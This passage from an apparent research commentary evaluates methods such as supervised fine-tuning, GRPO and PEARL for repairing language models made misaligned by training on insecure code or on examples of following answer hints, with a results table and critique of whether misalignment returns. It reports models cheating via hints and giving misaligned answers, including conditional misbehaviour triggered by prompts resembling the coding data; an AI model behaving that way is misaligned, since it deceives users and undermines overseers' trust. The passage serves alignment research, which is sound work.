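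In the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples, perhaps because its training data dealt directly with the hints. Gradient ascent reduced Qwen's cheating to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. It still answered 39.5% of questions without hints correctly, compared with 46.8% before the repair, so when a hint was present, the repair had mostly replaced cheating with other failures.

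The broad behaviour has no specific cue to train against, so the researchers used general safety data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B after different amounts of new training on insecure code. Before any repair, 29.5% of the model's answers were misaligned.

| Starting model | No new examples | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
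| Repaired with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Repaired with supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Repaired with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The GRPO and PEARL models in the table first had a short round of supervised fine-tuning. PEARL also generated up to three times as many answers during training as GRPO. When the researchers had both methods generate the same number of answers, without the initial fine-tuning for GRPO, the rates after 18,000 examples were 0.12% for PEARL and 1.5% for GRPO. PEARL still did better, but by fewer percentage points than in the table. The same language model rewarded PEARL's answers and judged the results, though three other judges rated at most 1.4% of its answers as misaligned.

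He and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning fragile because the misalignment comes back when the repaired model is trained on insecure code. But the original model became misaligned faster. Over the first 2,000 examples, its misalignment rate rose by 11.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the model repaired with supervised fine-tuning, so $S$ is −8.5 points. In this case, therefore, the behaviour's return is not evidence of a hidden remnant. PEARL's much flatter curve does not establish that it removed the mechanism either, because its training may have added strong resistance to misalignment. A better comparison would give the original model the same safety training before exposing it to insecure code.

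There was no equivalent comparison for cheating, and the original GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints 26.1% of the time. After PEARL and 2,000 cheating examples, the model was still less easily misled than the original.

The triggered behaviour came back more readily than the broad one, although one might expect the opposite if discrete behaviours are easier to remove. However, the new cheating examples taught exactly the behaviour that the researchers measured, whereas the insecure code had to affect answers about unrelated subjects. In the models repaired with supervised fine-tuning, harmless training roughly doubled the cheating in GPT-OSS-20B but reduced broad misalignment from 3.6% to 0.9%.

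The broad results also come from standard questions, including a second set of 48 on which PEARL's rate stayed at or below 2.0%. In *Conditional misalignment*, models with near-zero rates on similar questions misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. PEARL's low rates therefore don't rule out the same problem.
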